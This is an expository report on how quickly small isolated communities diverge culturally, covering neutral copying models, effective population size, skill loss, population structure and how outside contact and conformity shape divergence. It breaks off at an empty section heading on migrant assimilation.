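# Cultural Drift in Small Isolated Communities and How Fast It Happens

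## Cultural drift and the ways to measure its speed

Small groups that live apart from the rest of society tend to become different from it. Their speech changes, they develop their own routines and jokes, and sometimes they come to disagree with the people back home about right and wrong. Anthropologists, linguists, psychologists and historians have written about this, and since the 1980s a school of modellers has studied it using mathematics from population genetics. It is harder to say how quickly this happens, partly because "quickly" can mean several things.

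Suppose twelve adults settle in a place cut off from everyone else, bringing the language, manners and opinions of the society they left. One visitor comes after a year, another after ten years, and a third after a hundred, when the residents are the founders' grandchildren and great-grandchildren. To say how different from home each visitor finds the place, we have to establish what counts as a difference, what produced it, and what unit of time to measure it in.

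### What there is to change

Most researchers in the field start from a definition by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical. They define culture as information that people acquire from others, through teaching, imitation or other social learning, and that can affect what they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses an equally broad definition that includes beliefs, skills, languages and institutional rules. On this view, culture is held by individuals. One person knows how to make a Cornish pasty, and "Cornish culture" is a loose name for what many such people know and do. This view suits a group of twelve rather well, because the group's whole culture is what its twelve members know and do. If only two of them know a song, one death halves the number who know it.

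Most traits come in alternative forms, called variants. For example, some English speakers say "chid" as the past tense of "to chide" and others say "chided", and each of them learned it from somebody else (Cultural Evolution Society, *What is cultural evolution?*). A convention is an arbitrary shared practice that people follow because others do, such as driving on a particular side of the road (Beheim and Bell 2024, *Why cultural distance can promote*). Left and right work equally well, as long as everybody picks the same one.

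A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect of each other and enforce. Beheim and Bell give the example of queue-jumping, which brings angry sanctions where it is rare but could sustain itself as a way of taking turns, or even become the norm, where it is common. The pressure that holds a norm in place can therefore also hold its opposite in place once enough people have switched, perhaps four or five in a group of twelve.

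A value is a person's lasting view of what matters, such as thrift or honesty towards strangers, that guides choices across many situations. Nunn, an economist at Harvard, treats beliefs and values as at least partly learned from others and shaped by tradition. He argues that they evolve slowly enough to become poorly suited to people's circumstances when the world changes.

A natural working assumption is that slang and daily routines change fastest, followed by conventions, then norms, and finally core values. A new nickname for the generator takes no effort and offends nobody. Conventions change more slowly because anyone who switches alone loses out, norms because other people punish the switch, and values because so many of a person's other choices depend on them. This order still needs to be tested against the evidence, and some cases don't seem to fit it. Countries drive on the same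 side of the road for generations, while converts to a new sect can change their minds about property and marriage within a few years.

### Drift and the other causes of divergence

Divergence here means a growing difference between a group and the outside society, whatever the cause. Cultural drift is one of several causes. It is random change in which ideas or habits are common in a group, and it results from chance in who copies whom.

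Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, illustrate drift with fifteen imaginary people, each of whom starts with a different variant. In every round, three of them invent something new and the other twelve each copy a random person from the round before. After three rounds, only five of the fifteen original variants survive, and they do so because people happened to copy them, not because anyone preferred them. The effect is stronger in small groups, where each person's choice of whom to copy shifts the totals more. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, point out that even a harmful variant can become common this way in a small population.

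Writers used the term "cultural drift" loosely for decades before its strict sense settled. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, describe how they confused change that pushes in one direction with the accumulation of small unbiased variations. In the 1960s the archaeologist Lewis Binford tried to clarify the term with analogies from genetics. He thought drift could account for minor variations in the artefacts of different groups where no obvious advantage explained them, but he doubted that it was strong enough to change norms. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman supplied the formal mathematics in 1981. If Binford was right, random copying will alter the twelve settlers' slang and the way they decorate their mugs, but any deeper change will need another explanation.

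There are several other explanations. The settlers may adapt to their surroundings. Where water is scarce, people stop showering every day, and after a while daily showers look wasteful. They may also argue for one rule over another and then choose collectively. Richerson and colleagues describe team leaders who pick cooperative, skilled people and expel troublesome ones, which shifts the group's average without anyone changing their mind. The group also differs from its home society from the first day, because twelve people are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, which such teams never are, a habit that one person in ten has at home would be missing from the group about 28% of the time.

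When a leader argues for a rule or imposes it, the change is not drift. But if everybody copies the most visible person, quirks included, chance has more effect and the group behaves as though it had far fewer members. Richerson and colleagues argue that anyone with outsized influence reduces the population's effective size in this way, meaning the size of an idealised group that would drift as fast as the real one.

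The outside society also changes while the settlers are away. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, the economist Robin Hanson remarks that people who reach old age find that the world has changed around them, apparently even in its deepest values. A group that kept its founders' habits exactly for sixty years would still end up quite different from the outside society, because that society would have changed.

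These causes are hard to separate in practice, even with good data. Farmers in the Merzbach valley in western Germany made decorated pots for about four centuries, beginning around 5300 BC, and Bentley and colleagues found that the popularity of the motifs fitted random copying well. According to Billiard and Alvergne, Stephen Shennan, one of the three researchers on that study, had already examined the same pottery with J. R. Wilkinson using different statistics, and had concluded that people in the later phase preferred novelty. A later, more careful test by Shennan and Anne Kandler again rejected pure chance. If specialists can disagree about sherds they can count, a diary from one polar winter will rarely be enough to show whether a habit spread by luck or because somebody liked it.

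Hanson, who has written a lot about drift in artificial minds, uses "cultural drift" in a looser sense. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he worries about changes in norms and status markers that carry whole societies away from what helps them survive, with too little competition between cultures to correct the drift. He sets songs and technology aside. He argues that people who deal with each other every day can easily have different tastes in music but cannot so easily live by different norms.

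One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that drift should now be weaker than ever, because the world's population is larger than ever. That is a fair point on the strict definition. Hanson replied that most cultural drift is not statistical fluctuation of the kind that affects DNA. When another reader asked why he used the word at all, Hanson asked for a better one. He has in mind chance events on a larger scale. *Culture-Oriented History*, on the same blog, gives the Second World War as an example. Hanson considers Hitler's rise and Germany's defeat pretty random events that brought enormous cultural changes. Similarly, one faction of the twelve settlers might happen to win a quarrel over the food stores, after which everybody lives by that faction's rules on everything else as well. In this report's terms, that is divergence partly caused by luck, but it is not drift.

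### Three ways to count time

Calendar years are the obvious unit for measuring the speed of drift. Ships' logs and parish registers are dated, and the outside society changes over calendar time regardless of what the settlers do.

Another way to measure the speed of drift is by the number of interactions. People pick up a word because they hear it, so how often they hear each other may matter more than how much time has passed. Twelve people form 66 pairs, and if every pair talks just once a day, they have about 24,000 conversations in a year, all within the group. Somebody in a city may talk just as much, but with people who also talk to thousands of others. If the speed of drift depends on conversation, a group in a hut could drift as much in a single winter as it would in many ordinary years.

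The remaining unit is the generation of learners, which passes when newcomers have learned a group's ways from the people already there. If the newcomers are children, a generation lasts about 25 years, but if they are novices in a monastery or the next crew at a research station, it may last one year. Culture also changes faster when people learn from their peers than when they learn from their parents, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

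Time counted in years, conversations and generations can differ widely. After ten years with no births or arrivals, the settlers have had some 240,000 conversations but no new generation. Models of copying measure time in rounds, which have no fixed length. Bentley and colleagues treated a phase of the Merzbach pottery as roughly a generation, perhaps 25 years, but used decades for American first names. They acknowledge that the innovation rate (the chance that a person adopts something new in a given round instead of copying) depends on an arbitrary choice of time step. Fifty rounds could represent fifty days of conversation in a kitchen or 1,250 years of pottery-making. Anyone who wants to calculate a speed from such a model has to choose the length of a round, because the model doesn't determine it.

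### Measuring the distance

To measure the speed of drift, researchers also need to know how far groups have diverged. The usual measure is F_ST, which population geneticists devised to compare populations and researchers of culture later adopted. It is the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and it runs from 0 to 1. Near 0, as Beheim and Bell explain, each group is about as varied as the whole population, while near 1, each group is almost uniform and nearly all the variation is between groups.

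In the earlier example of "chid" and "chided", if nine of the twelve settlers say "chid" and only a quarter of people at home do, F_ST is 0.25, counting the two groups equally. If half of each group says "chid", F_ST is 0. If all twelve settlers say "chid" while people at home remain evenly split, F_ST is only about 0.33, well short of 1, because people at home still vary even though the settlers are uniform.

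*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* collects earlier estimates of cultural differences. Whole countries differed by 0.10 to 0.20 on the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire about attitudes and beliefs, and groups within a single country differed by up to 0.12. Genetic differences between populations are typically about a tenth as large. A team that reached 0.15 on the same questions would therefore differ from its home population about as much as one country differs from another.

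Beheim and Bell warn that the F_ST formula sets no threshold for a large or small value. The result also depends on which traits are measured. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* reports separate figures for 44 vineyard practices in three groups of Californian winegrowers, and a team could likewise score high on vocabulary and close to zero on values. With only twelve people, one person's change of mind noticeably changes the result. F_ST also doesn't identify causes, so a high value is not evidence of drift in particular.

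### Emulated minds, and why the evidence comes from islands and ice

An emulated mind is a hypothetical software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* describes scanning a biological brain, then simulating it on a computer closely enough to preserve its functions. Moving the program to a faster computer would make the person think faster. The speed-up factor, written s, is the number of years that an emulated mind experiences in one calendar year. At s = 100, a team of emulated minds experiences a century in each calendar year. An outsider who takes an hour to answer a message keeps the team waiting for more than four days, so the team is fairly isolated even when it can contact outsiders at any time. Hanson expects digital minds to reach any given cultural distance sooner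 than biological humans would because they run faster.

Nobody has built an emulated person, but one would by assumption have a human psychology, so the closest available evidence is what isolation does to ordinary humans. How far that evidence carries over depends on whether drift is measured in calendar years, years of experience, or generations. A team of twelve running at 100 times human speed (s = 100) would have a hundred years of conversation in one calendar year, but perhaps no new generation of learners.

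The evidence comes from four kinds of source, each with its own limits. Mathematical models can calculate the effects of group size, copying rate and outside contact over any number of rounds, but they cannot establish that real people copy as the equations assume. Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence of cause because they can vary one thing at a time, such as group size. However, they usually last a few hours, and the participants have little reason to care about the outcome. Studies of polar and space crews follow people in real isolation, sometimes with measurements before, during and after, but the crews are small, heavily selected, and know the date they will go home. Only the histories of islands and closed communities cover decades and centuries. Each of these happened once, with its own founders and accidents, so there is no matching case to compare it with.

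## What copying models say about group size

Small groups lose variety faster than large ones, and if people copy each other at random, how much faster is easy to calculate. The usual tool is the neutral copying model, which population geneticists call the Wright–Fisher model. "Neutral" means that no variant is better than any other, so nobody has a reason to copy one person rather than another.

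In one copying model, each of N people has one variant of some trait, such as a word for the evening meal. In every round, each person picks a member of the group at random, possibly themselves, and adopts the word that member used in the previous round. With a small probability μ, a person instead invents a word that is new to the group. The example by Bentley, Hahn and Shennan follows these rules, with N = 15 and μ = 0.2.

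### How quickly variety disappears

Leave innovation out at first. A convenient measure of a group's variety is the chance that two different members, picked at random, use different words. Call it H. For two people to differ after a round of copying, they must have copied two different members, and those two must have differed already. The chance that both copied the same member is 1/N, so on average:

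H after the round = (1 − 1/N) × H before it

A group of twelve loses a twelfth of its remaining variety in each round of copying, so it loses half of its original variety after about 8 rounds. A group of 1,000 loses a tenth of a percent per round and needs about 693 rounds to lose half.

Single groups vary a lot around these averages. If six of the twelve settlers say "tea" and six say "supper", the group will take about 17 rounds on average to agree on one word, and it is equally likely to be either one. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) shows the same thing with simulated populations of 10 to 10,000 that all start from an even split. The small populations fluctuate a lot and soon settle on one variant, while the large ones take far longer to move apart. Given enough time, though, even very large populations diverge as much as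 small ones.

### Uniform, but on average no further from home

A uniform group can still resemble the population it came from. Suppose that a quarter of people at home say "chid" and the rest say "chided", and that three of the twelve settlers also say "chid" at first. A random settler and a random person at home then have a 62.5% chance of using the same form (0.25² + 0.75²).

Drift will eventually leave the settlers with a single form. Each founder's form is equally likely to be the one that survives, so the odds are three to one in favour of "chided". If "chided" survives, a settler will match somebody from home 75% of the time, and if "chid" survives, only 25% of the time. The average, weighted by the odds, is again 62.5%. The same holds for any trait and after any number of rounds, because random copying does not change the expected share of each variant. Bentley and colleagues noted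 a related pattern in variants that appear at about the same time. Their average popularity stays the same over the years, but the gap between the popular and unpopular ones widens.

In this example F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, rises from 0 to 0.14 if the settlers all end up saying "chided" and to 0.60 if they all end up saying "chid", partly because they no longer vary among themselves. But across a hundred habits with the same three-to-one split, they would end up with the majority form from home in about 75 and the minority form in about 25. Their habits as a whole would resemble those of one fairly ordinary person from home, though they would come from all twelve founders. Drift alone can't give them a habit that none of the founders had.

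### Why a big group changes no faster

Innovation introduces new habits, and a larger group has more inventors, so one might expect its habits to change faster in the long run. If each person has a 1% chance of innovating in each round, a group of 1,000 produces an average of ten innovations per round, while a group of twelve produces about one every eight rounds.

A larger group produces more innovations, but each has a smaller chance of taking over. If innovation stopped today, copying would continue until everybody shared one variant, which would come from one of the N people now present. Nothing favours any of them, so each has a 1/N chance of being its source. An innovation starts with one person, so its chance of taking over is also 1/N. If each person innovates at rate μ per round, the group produces Nμ innovations per round. Multiplying by 1/N gives μ, so in the long run one variant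 replaces another at the rate at which a single person innovates, whatever the group's size.

| With μ = 1% | 12 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to lose half the variety, without innovation | 8 | 693 |
| Innovations per round | 0.12 | 10 |
| Chance that a given innovation takes over | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Takeovers per 100 rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds that a successful takeover lasts | about 23 | about 2,000 |

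"Taking over" means something slightly different in the larger group. Ten new variants appear there in every round, so no variant is ever universal. An innovation takes over when everybody's current habit traces back to it through a chain of copying and later invention. In simulations for *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, a population divided into groups built up copying errors at a rate proportional to μ but a little below it, partly because some errors undid earlier ones.

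We can get the same result by tracing one settler's word back through the people it was copied from. At each step there is a chance μ that the person invented the word instead of copying it, so the chance that it goes back to a founder after t rounds is (1 − μ)^t. If the words used at home don't change, the chance that a settler matches somebody at home shrinks by that factor, whatever the group size N. At μ = 1%, the chance of a match halves in about 69 rounds, or in about 34 if people at home innovate at the same rate.

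In the first few dozen rounds of copying, a small isolated group mainly becomes more uniform, and its culture diverges from that of its parent community at a rate that doesn't depend on the group's size. If small groups do change faster over the long run, the likely reasons under this model are that their members innovate more, perhaps because nobody is around to find it odd, or that they lack the outside contact that would have kept them closer to the parent community.

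Innovation also replaces some of the variety that drift removes. According to Bentley and colleagues, once innovation and drift balance, the chance that two random people share a variant is 1/(1 + 2Nμ), where N is the number of people and μ is the chance that a person invents a new variant in a given round. At μ = 1%, two people share a variant about 81% of the time in a group of twelve and less than 5% of the time in a group of 1,000. To bring the chance down to 50%, each person in the group of twelve would have to invent a new variant about once every 24 rounds.

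### First names, pots and pop charts

These results matter little unless people sometimes copy at random. Under neutral copying, most variants stay rare and a few become very popular. The distribution is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, a pattern known as a power law. In their 2004 paper, Bentley and colleagues found this pattern in American first names, in the Merzbach pottery, and in patents, where they treated each citation of an earlier patent as an act of copying.

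They also tested a more precise prediction. The shape of the curve depends on Nμ, so a set of names with more innovation should have a steeper slope. A sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census contained 4,275 female first names and 1,219 male ones. From that ratio, they calculated that the female and male slopes should differ by 0.13, and the difference in lists of baby names by decade was 0.14. In the Merzbach valley, the number of motifs in use rose and fell with the number of occupied houses, as expected if larger groups keep more variety.

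A good fit to a power law is only weak evidence of neutral copying, because many other processes produce the same curve. Kandler and Shennan (2013), in *A non-equilibrium neutral model for analysing cultural change*, give the example of Hittite ceramic bowls. The popularity of the bowl types passed a test for neutral copying, but a closer look showed that popularity was related to the bowls' physical characteristics, which should not have mattered if the potters had copied without preference.

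In *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying* (2007), Bentley, Lipo and colleagues simulated populations of 250 to 2,000 people and counted how many new variants entered the list of the y most popular ones in each round. The number was about y√μ, where μ is the innovation rate, and population size made no noticeable difference. For example, a top 40 with an innovation rate of 1% would have about four new entries per round.

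Turnover on real charts was also steady. Between 1963 and 1985, about 5.6% of the albums on the Billboard pop chart dropped out each week. That fraction hardly changed when the chart grew from 150 to 200 albums, or as the American population increased. Dog breeds also fitted the formula, except for Dalmatians, which became popular too suddenly for random copying to explain. The researchers attributed this to the re-release of Disney's *101 Dalmatians*.

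Eriksson, Jansson and Sjöstrand (2010) treated the formula as a conjecture in *Bentley's conjecture on popularity toplist turnover under random copying*. In *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, Evans and Giometto (2011) checked it against about 6,000 combinations of group size, list length and innovation rate. They found it roughly right when innovations are plentiful, although turnover rose weakly with population, by about 50% between 180 people and 4,000.

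The square-root formula doesn't hold when innovations are scarce compared with the length of the list. There are then fewer variants than places on the list, so every innovation gets on and usually drops off in the next round. The number of new entries per round is Nμ, which depends on group size. For our twelve settlers, a list of the five most popular nicknames would gain 0.12 entries per round at μ = 1%, while the formula gives 0.5. The steady turnover on the Billboard chart is therefore a poor guide to groups this small.

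### Effective population size

So far, every member of the group has been equally likely to serve as a model. In real groups, some people have a lot of influence and others have almost none, and the effective population size allows for this. For a group whose size stays constant, Deffner and colleagues give it as

effective size = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in how many people copy each member in a round. When everybody copies at random, σ² is just below 1 and the effective size equals N. If a few members get most of the copying, σ² goes up and the effective size goes down.

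If only R people are copied in each round, the effective size is exactly R. A group of twelve that copies only three of its members drifts like a group of three and loses half its variety in under two rounds instead of eight. If everybody copies one leader, the effective size is 1 and all variety is gone after one round.

Deffner and colleagues pick new role models at random in every round. A group with one permanent leader would behave differently after the first round, because its habits would then change only when the leader's did. Partial influence matters too. If each of the twelve members copies the leader half the time and a random member otherwise, the chance that two of them have just copied the same person is about 31%, rather than the 8% expected if they all copied at random. With random copying, we would expect a 31% chance in a group of about three.

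Drift is also faster when people change their habits one at a time. In the Wright–Fisher model everybody switches at once, but people living together are more likely to switch one by one, which geneticists represent with a variation called the Moran model. At the decay rate Evans and Giometto give for it, twelve people lose half their variety after about 50 individual changes. That is a little over four rounds of twelve changes each, so drift runs about twice as fast as in the Wright–Fisher model.

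Every trait has its own effective size, since people copy slang from anybody but may learn how to run the generator from only one person. Effective size also depends on a group's history. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that had briefly shrunk to 10 members ten generations earlier. Its effective size is only about 92, so it drifts faster than a population that has always had 500 members. They add that culture might recover from such a bottleneck much faster than genes do.

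Under conformity, people adopt the majority's variant more often than they would by copying at random. While a popular variant is spreading, few people's habits get copied, so the effective size drops sharply. Once nearly everybody has the same variant, it no longer matters whom anyone copies, and the effective size returns to about N even though the variety is gone. Someone who measured only the effective size at that point would not detect the loss.

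### Losing skills

Losing the knowledge of how to make a fishing net may harm a community far more than losing a synonym. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this kind of harmful loss happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost valuable skills and technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. Henrich's explanation doesn't require them to have been less capable than people on the mainland. Hard skills need many learners. *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, a modelling tutorial, points out that if only a few people can make a fishhook, the craft may die out when one of them forgets it or fails to teach it.

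This is not neutral copying, because everybody tries to imitate the most skilled person. Most of them end up worse than their model, and a few end up better by luck. Let α be the amount by which learners typically fall short, and σ the spread of their results (here not the variance in who gets copied). Each round, the average skill in a group of N learners changes by

−α + σ × (ln N + 0.58)

The logarithm is there because the best of many attempts is better than the best of a few. If the result is negative, the group gradually loses the skill. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model as a simulation, estimates that keeping a simple skill (α = 7σ) takes about 639 people and keeping a complex one (α = 9σ) takes about 4,806. Twelve people could keep only skills with an α up to about 3.1σ, less than half that of the simple skill. Good teaching could reduce α, and a group with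 written manuals would probably be better off.

One criticism of the argument comes from Baldini, who pointed out in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* that every learner in Henrich's model can see the whole population. When he limited learners to realistically small circles, population size had little effect on the level of skill a society eventually reached. The size of each person's circle and the rate of copying errors usually mattered much more. Population size also had only a slight effect on how quickly a society reached that level, unless innovation was very rare.

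*Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (2014) reports simulations in which people must learn some things before they can learn others. The pattern was much the same with 100, 225 and 400 people. In an experiment by Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), successive generations of participants built paper planes, and the designs improved most in the smaller populations.

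Baldini's result means that a village of 500 may do about as well as a nation if people in both learn from a few dozen others. That probably doesn't help a group of twelve, whose size limits each settler to learning from at most eleven others.

### Many small groups can keep what one large group loses

How people are divided into groups can matter as much as how many people there are. Lipo, DiNapoli and colleagues studied this using Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* (2021). Polynesian voyagers settled the island, which is about 2,000 km from its nearest neighbour, in the 12th or 13th century. It never had more than about 5,000 people, but they seem to have lived in many small, fairly independent communities around stone platforms called *ahu*.

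The researchers simulated 5,000 people with no innovation, so variants could only disappear. They divided the people into 20, 50 or 200 communities, had them copy mostly within their own community, and varied how many other communities each one was linked to. The island as a whole kept more variants when it had more communities and fewer links between them.

Dividing a population into small isolated communities can preserve variety overall, even though small groups lose variety faster. With 200 communities of 25 people, each loses half of its internal variety in about 17 rounds of copying. But different communities settle on different variants, so a variant that dies out in one place survives in another. A single well-mixed population of 5,000 would keep its variety for much longer than any one community, but would eventually settle on one variant. Derex and Mesoudi similarly argue in *Cumulative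 Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that limits on the flow of information can help a population accumulate innovations.

Lipo and colleagues then modelled 150 communities at the sites of the actual platforms and got the same result. They suggest that this layout helped the islanders remember rare but vital knowledge, such as how to get through a long drought. The shapes of obsidian tools and earth ovens vary from place to place, which fits the picture of local communities. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true number of communities and that much of the island's material remains unrecorded. The simulations also can't show that people lived this way because it preserved knowledge. Shared springs or family land might explain it as well.

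Ten separate teams of twelve would together preserve most of what their founders knew, but each team would lose a lot of it, and different teams would lose different things.

### Where random copying fails

Kandler and Shennan designed a test that measures change over time instead of popularity at one moment. They used pottery made about 7,000 years ago in early farming settlements in south-west Germany, and divided it into phases of 25 to 62 years. For each phase, they counted how many of the decorative motifs in use at the start were still in use at the end, and compared that with the number expected under random copying.

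Kandler and Shennan found that more motifs survived, especially rare ones, than their copying model predicted. They had assumed one opportunity for copying per year, which is probably too few, and more would have made the mismatch worse. Conformity can't explain the mismatch because it eliminates rare variants even faster. A preference for rare motifs could keep enough of them in use, but in five of the six transitions it would have produced a different pattern of popularity from the one in the excavated pottery. Kandler and Shennan concluded that some kind of selection was at work but couldn't identify it. If their potters are typical, real groups lose minority habits more slowly than the halving times above suggest.

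Values are harder to model as random copying than pottery is. Bentley and colleagues chose names, motifs and patent numbers because these are easy to tell apart and people reproduce them almost perfectly. A settler can pick up a nickname by hearing it once, but nobody becomes thrifty just by watching a thrifty neighbour. People also hold values to different degrees and can give reasons for them. In their 2007 paper, Bentley and colleagues set a similar limit on random copying. They thought that where some choices are really better than others, it made more sense to assume that people weigh the advantages and disadvantages for themselves, perhaps with some bias towards the majority.

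Even if values did spread by random copying, each round of copying would probably take much longer than it does for slang. If the twelve settlers reconsider their slang once a month, they will lose half of its variety in about eight months. If they reconsider their views on honesty or property once a decade, the same eight rounds will take eighty years, which is longer than most of them will live.

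## How much outside contact keeps a group from diverging

So far the twelve settlers have copied only one another. Drift removes most of their variety, and their own innovations gradually replace what they brought from home. Suppose instead that in each round, each person has some chance, the contact rate m, of picking up a variant from outside. Quite modest contact will keep the group similar to its home society if people copy at random, but the same contact may have almost no effect if they prefer to do what the majority does.

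### Wright's island model

The geneticist Sewall Wright devised the standard model of contact in 1931 to describe genes. In the model, a population lives on many islands, with N individuals on each. Every generation, migrants from the population as a whole replace a random fraction m of each island's inhabitants. Drift makes the islands diverge and migration makes them more alike, until F_ST, a measure of how much the islands differ, settles where the two effects balance.

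Yeaman, Bshary and Lehmann, in *The effect of innovation and sex-specific migration on neutral cultural differentiation*, replaced the genes with habits that the young learn from adults in their group. In this version F_ST is the chance that two members of a group got their variant from the same source inside it. For that to happen, neither can have taken a variant from outside in the latest round, which has probability (1 − m)². They may then have copied the same person, with probability 1/N. Otherwise they copied two different people, whose variants have a common source with the same probability as before. So in each round:

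F_ST after = (1 − m)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F_ST before]

Once F_ST stops changing, and if m is small, this simplifies to:

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nm)

Nm is the number of newcomers per round. With one newcomer per round, F_ST is about 1/3, whatever the size of the group. Drift is slower in a group of 1,000 than in a group of twelve, but one newcomer is also a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel. (For twelve people the approximation is a little off, and the full equation gives 0.30.)

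Genetics courses give this result as 0.2 instead of 1/3 because people carry most genes in pairs. N people therefore hold 2N copies, drift runs half as fast, and the formula becomes 1/(1 + 4Nm). A settler who says "chid" holds only one copy of the habit, so 1/3 is the right figure for culture.

Biologists often run the formula backwards to estimate the number of migrants from F_ST. *Influence of voltine ecotype and geographic distance on genetic and haplotype variation*, a study of the Asian corn borer moth, does this, assuming equal populations that exchange migrants evenly and have reached a balance. We can do the same for culture. *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared neighbouring countries on the World Values Survey and found an average F_ST of about 0.08. To stay that close to its neighbours under random copying, a group of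 twelve would need three or four of its members to take their variant from outside in every round.

It also matters whom people copy. If everybody copies one leader half the time, as in the last section, F_ST in a group of twelve with one newcomer per round rises from 0.30 to about 0.62 (assuming that a different person has this influence in each round). Yeaman and colleagues found a more extreme case, with chimpanzees and monkeys in mind. If only males move between groups and the young learn only from females, differences among the females don't depend on migration at all, because nobody copies the newcomers.

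### A small group beside a large society

Wright's model treats all islands alike, but the settlers are twelve people beside a society of millions. They may copy that society but will hardly influence it. Geneticists call this one-way case the continent–island model. *An allele-sharing, moment-based estimator of global, population-specific and population-pair FST* gives the FST formula for paired genes, which becomes 1/(1 + 2N(m + μ)) for single copies, where μ is the innovation rate.

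In that formula, innovation lowers F_ST just as contact does, because both add variety inside the group. But innovation makes the settlers less like people at home, the opposite of what contact does. A closed group of 1,000 with an innovation rate of 1% would end up with an F_ST of about 0.05, low enough to be mistaken for close kinship, even after its own inventions had replaced everything its founders brought.

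A better question is where a settler's variant came from. Trace it back as in the last section, but now with a chance m in each round that the holder took it from outside, besides the chance μ that they invented it. Sooner or later the trail ends, either outside or at an invention. So in the long run:

chance that the variant came from outside = m/(m + μ)

Suppose, for illustration, that settlers take variants from outside at a rate of m = 0.1 and invent them at a rate of μ = 0.01. The chance that a given variant came from the homeland is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. This chance depends only on the ratio of the two rates, not on their absolute speed or the size of the group. If the settlers take variants from outside as often as they invent them, half of their culture will come from the homeland. To get to 95%, they need nineteen outside variants for every invention.

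With these illustrative rates, the variants the founders brought soon have little influence. The chance that a variant in use was passed down from a founder, with no later contact or invention along the way, halves about every six rounds, compared with 69 rounds in a closed group with the same innovation rate. The outside variants in use will be about nine rounds old on average, so the settlers will lag behind changes in the outside society. That lag would be most of a year for slang if a round lasts a month, and about ninety years for views on property if a round lasts a decade.

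### Why conformity changes the answer

All this assumes random copying. In *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, Mesoudi (2018) asked what happens when people lean towards the majority. He simulated five groups, each starting out unanimous in its own variant, so that F_ST begins at 1. In each step, a fraction m of all the people move, at random, into the places other movers have left. Then everyone, including newcomers, looks at n people in their group and adopts one of the variants they see. The groups are too large for drift to matter.

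With random copying, differences between groups always disappear. Each step multiplies the gap between a group and the overall average by 1 − m, so it multiplies F_ST by (1 − m)². Mesoudi used contact rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, which he regarded as low, typical and high. To indicate real rates, he cited estimates that 10% to 33% of people in !Kung and Oxfordshire villages moved away from their home community during their lives. The table compares his results with the two formulas.

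| Contact rate per round (m) | Steps until Mesoudi's initial differences vanish | F_ST between groups of 12 when drift and contact balance | Chance that a variant came from outside, at μ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 10% | about 30 | 0.26 | 91% |
| 30% | about 10 | 0.07 | 97% |

Mesoudi then added conformity, with a strength a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 people copy at random, and at a = 1 they always adopt the most common variant among the n people they look at. If three of five people say "chid", a random copier has a 60% chance of saying it, and a copier with a = 0.1 has a 64% chance. At a contact rate of 1%, even this slight conformity keeps F_ST at about 0.87 indefinitely, whereas random copying would bring it to zero. F_ST stays at about 0.35 with a = 0.02 at the same contact rate, or with a = 0.2 at a contact rate of 10%.

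Newcomers adopt the local ways under both random copying and conformity, because nearly everybody they could copy is a local. The two differ in how often locals adopt foreign variants. In a group of 100 with one newcomer, each person who copies at random has a 1% chance of copying the newcomer, so on average one person still has the foreign variant after everyone has copied. Under conformity, people are less likely to adopt a variant that is rare among those they look at. With a = 0.1, a person who sees the foreign variant in one of five people adopts it with a probability of 18% instead of 20%. The group therefore loses about a tenth of its foreign variants in each step, while migration adds less than 1% of the group's size. The losses and gains balance when foreign variants are still a small minority.

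Conformity, however strong, cannot keep groups different when more than half of the people move between them in each step. When 30% move, it fails if people look at only three others, because a sample of three rarely shows what the local majority is. Its effect also weakens if newcomers mostly copy each other.

Timing matters for the settlers because conformity protects whatever the majority already does. If they arrive with the habits of home, conformity and outside contact both help preserve those habits. If chance or a persuasive leader then shifts most of them to a new habit, conformity will protect that one instead, and contact that would have been enough in the first month may no longer bring them back. Chance can shift the majority in a group of twelve, but Mesoudi's groups are too large for that.

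He found a similar tipping point for norms. In his second model, one group of cooperators receives migrants from a surrounding population in which nobody cooperates. Cooperators pay a cost of 0.2 to help the group and up to 0.1 to punish defectors, and each defector loses up to 0.5. Cooperating pays better than defecting once the share of cooperators exceeds:

(cost of cooperating + cost of punishing) / (penalty for defecting + cost of punishing)

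With these numbers the threshold is one half, and raising the penalty to 0.8 would lower it to a third. Conformity of about 0.4 preserves the norm at contact rates up to 10%. Weak conformity is worse than none, because once defectors are the majority, conformity favors them. Cooperation disappears in about 100 steps at a = 0.1, compared with several thousand without any conformity.

Contucci, Gallo and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Equilibria of culture contact derived from ingroup and outgroup attitudes*, present a model in which residents sometimes keep their culture and sometimes adopt the immigrants' opinions. The outcome depends on each group's cultural legacy and on how its members regard their own group and the other one. A group that despises the outside world could therefore have many visitors who barely influence its culture.

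### How fast migrants really change

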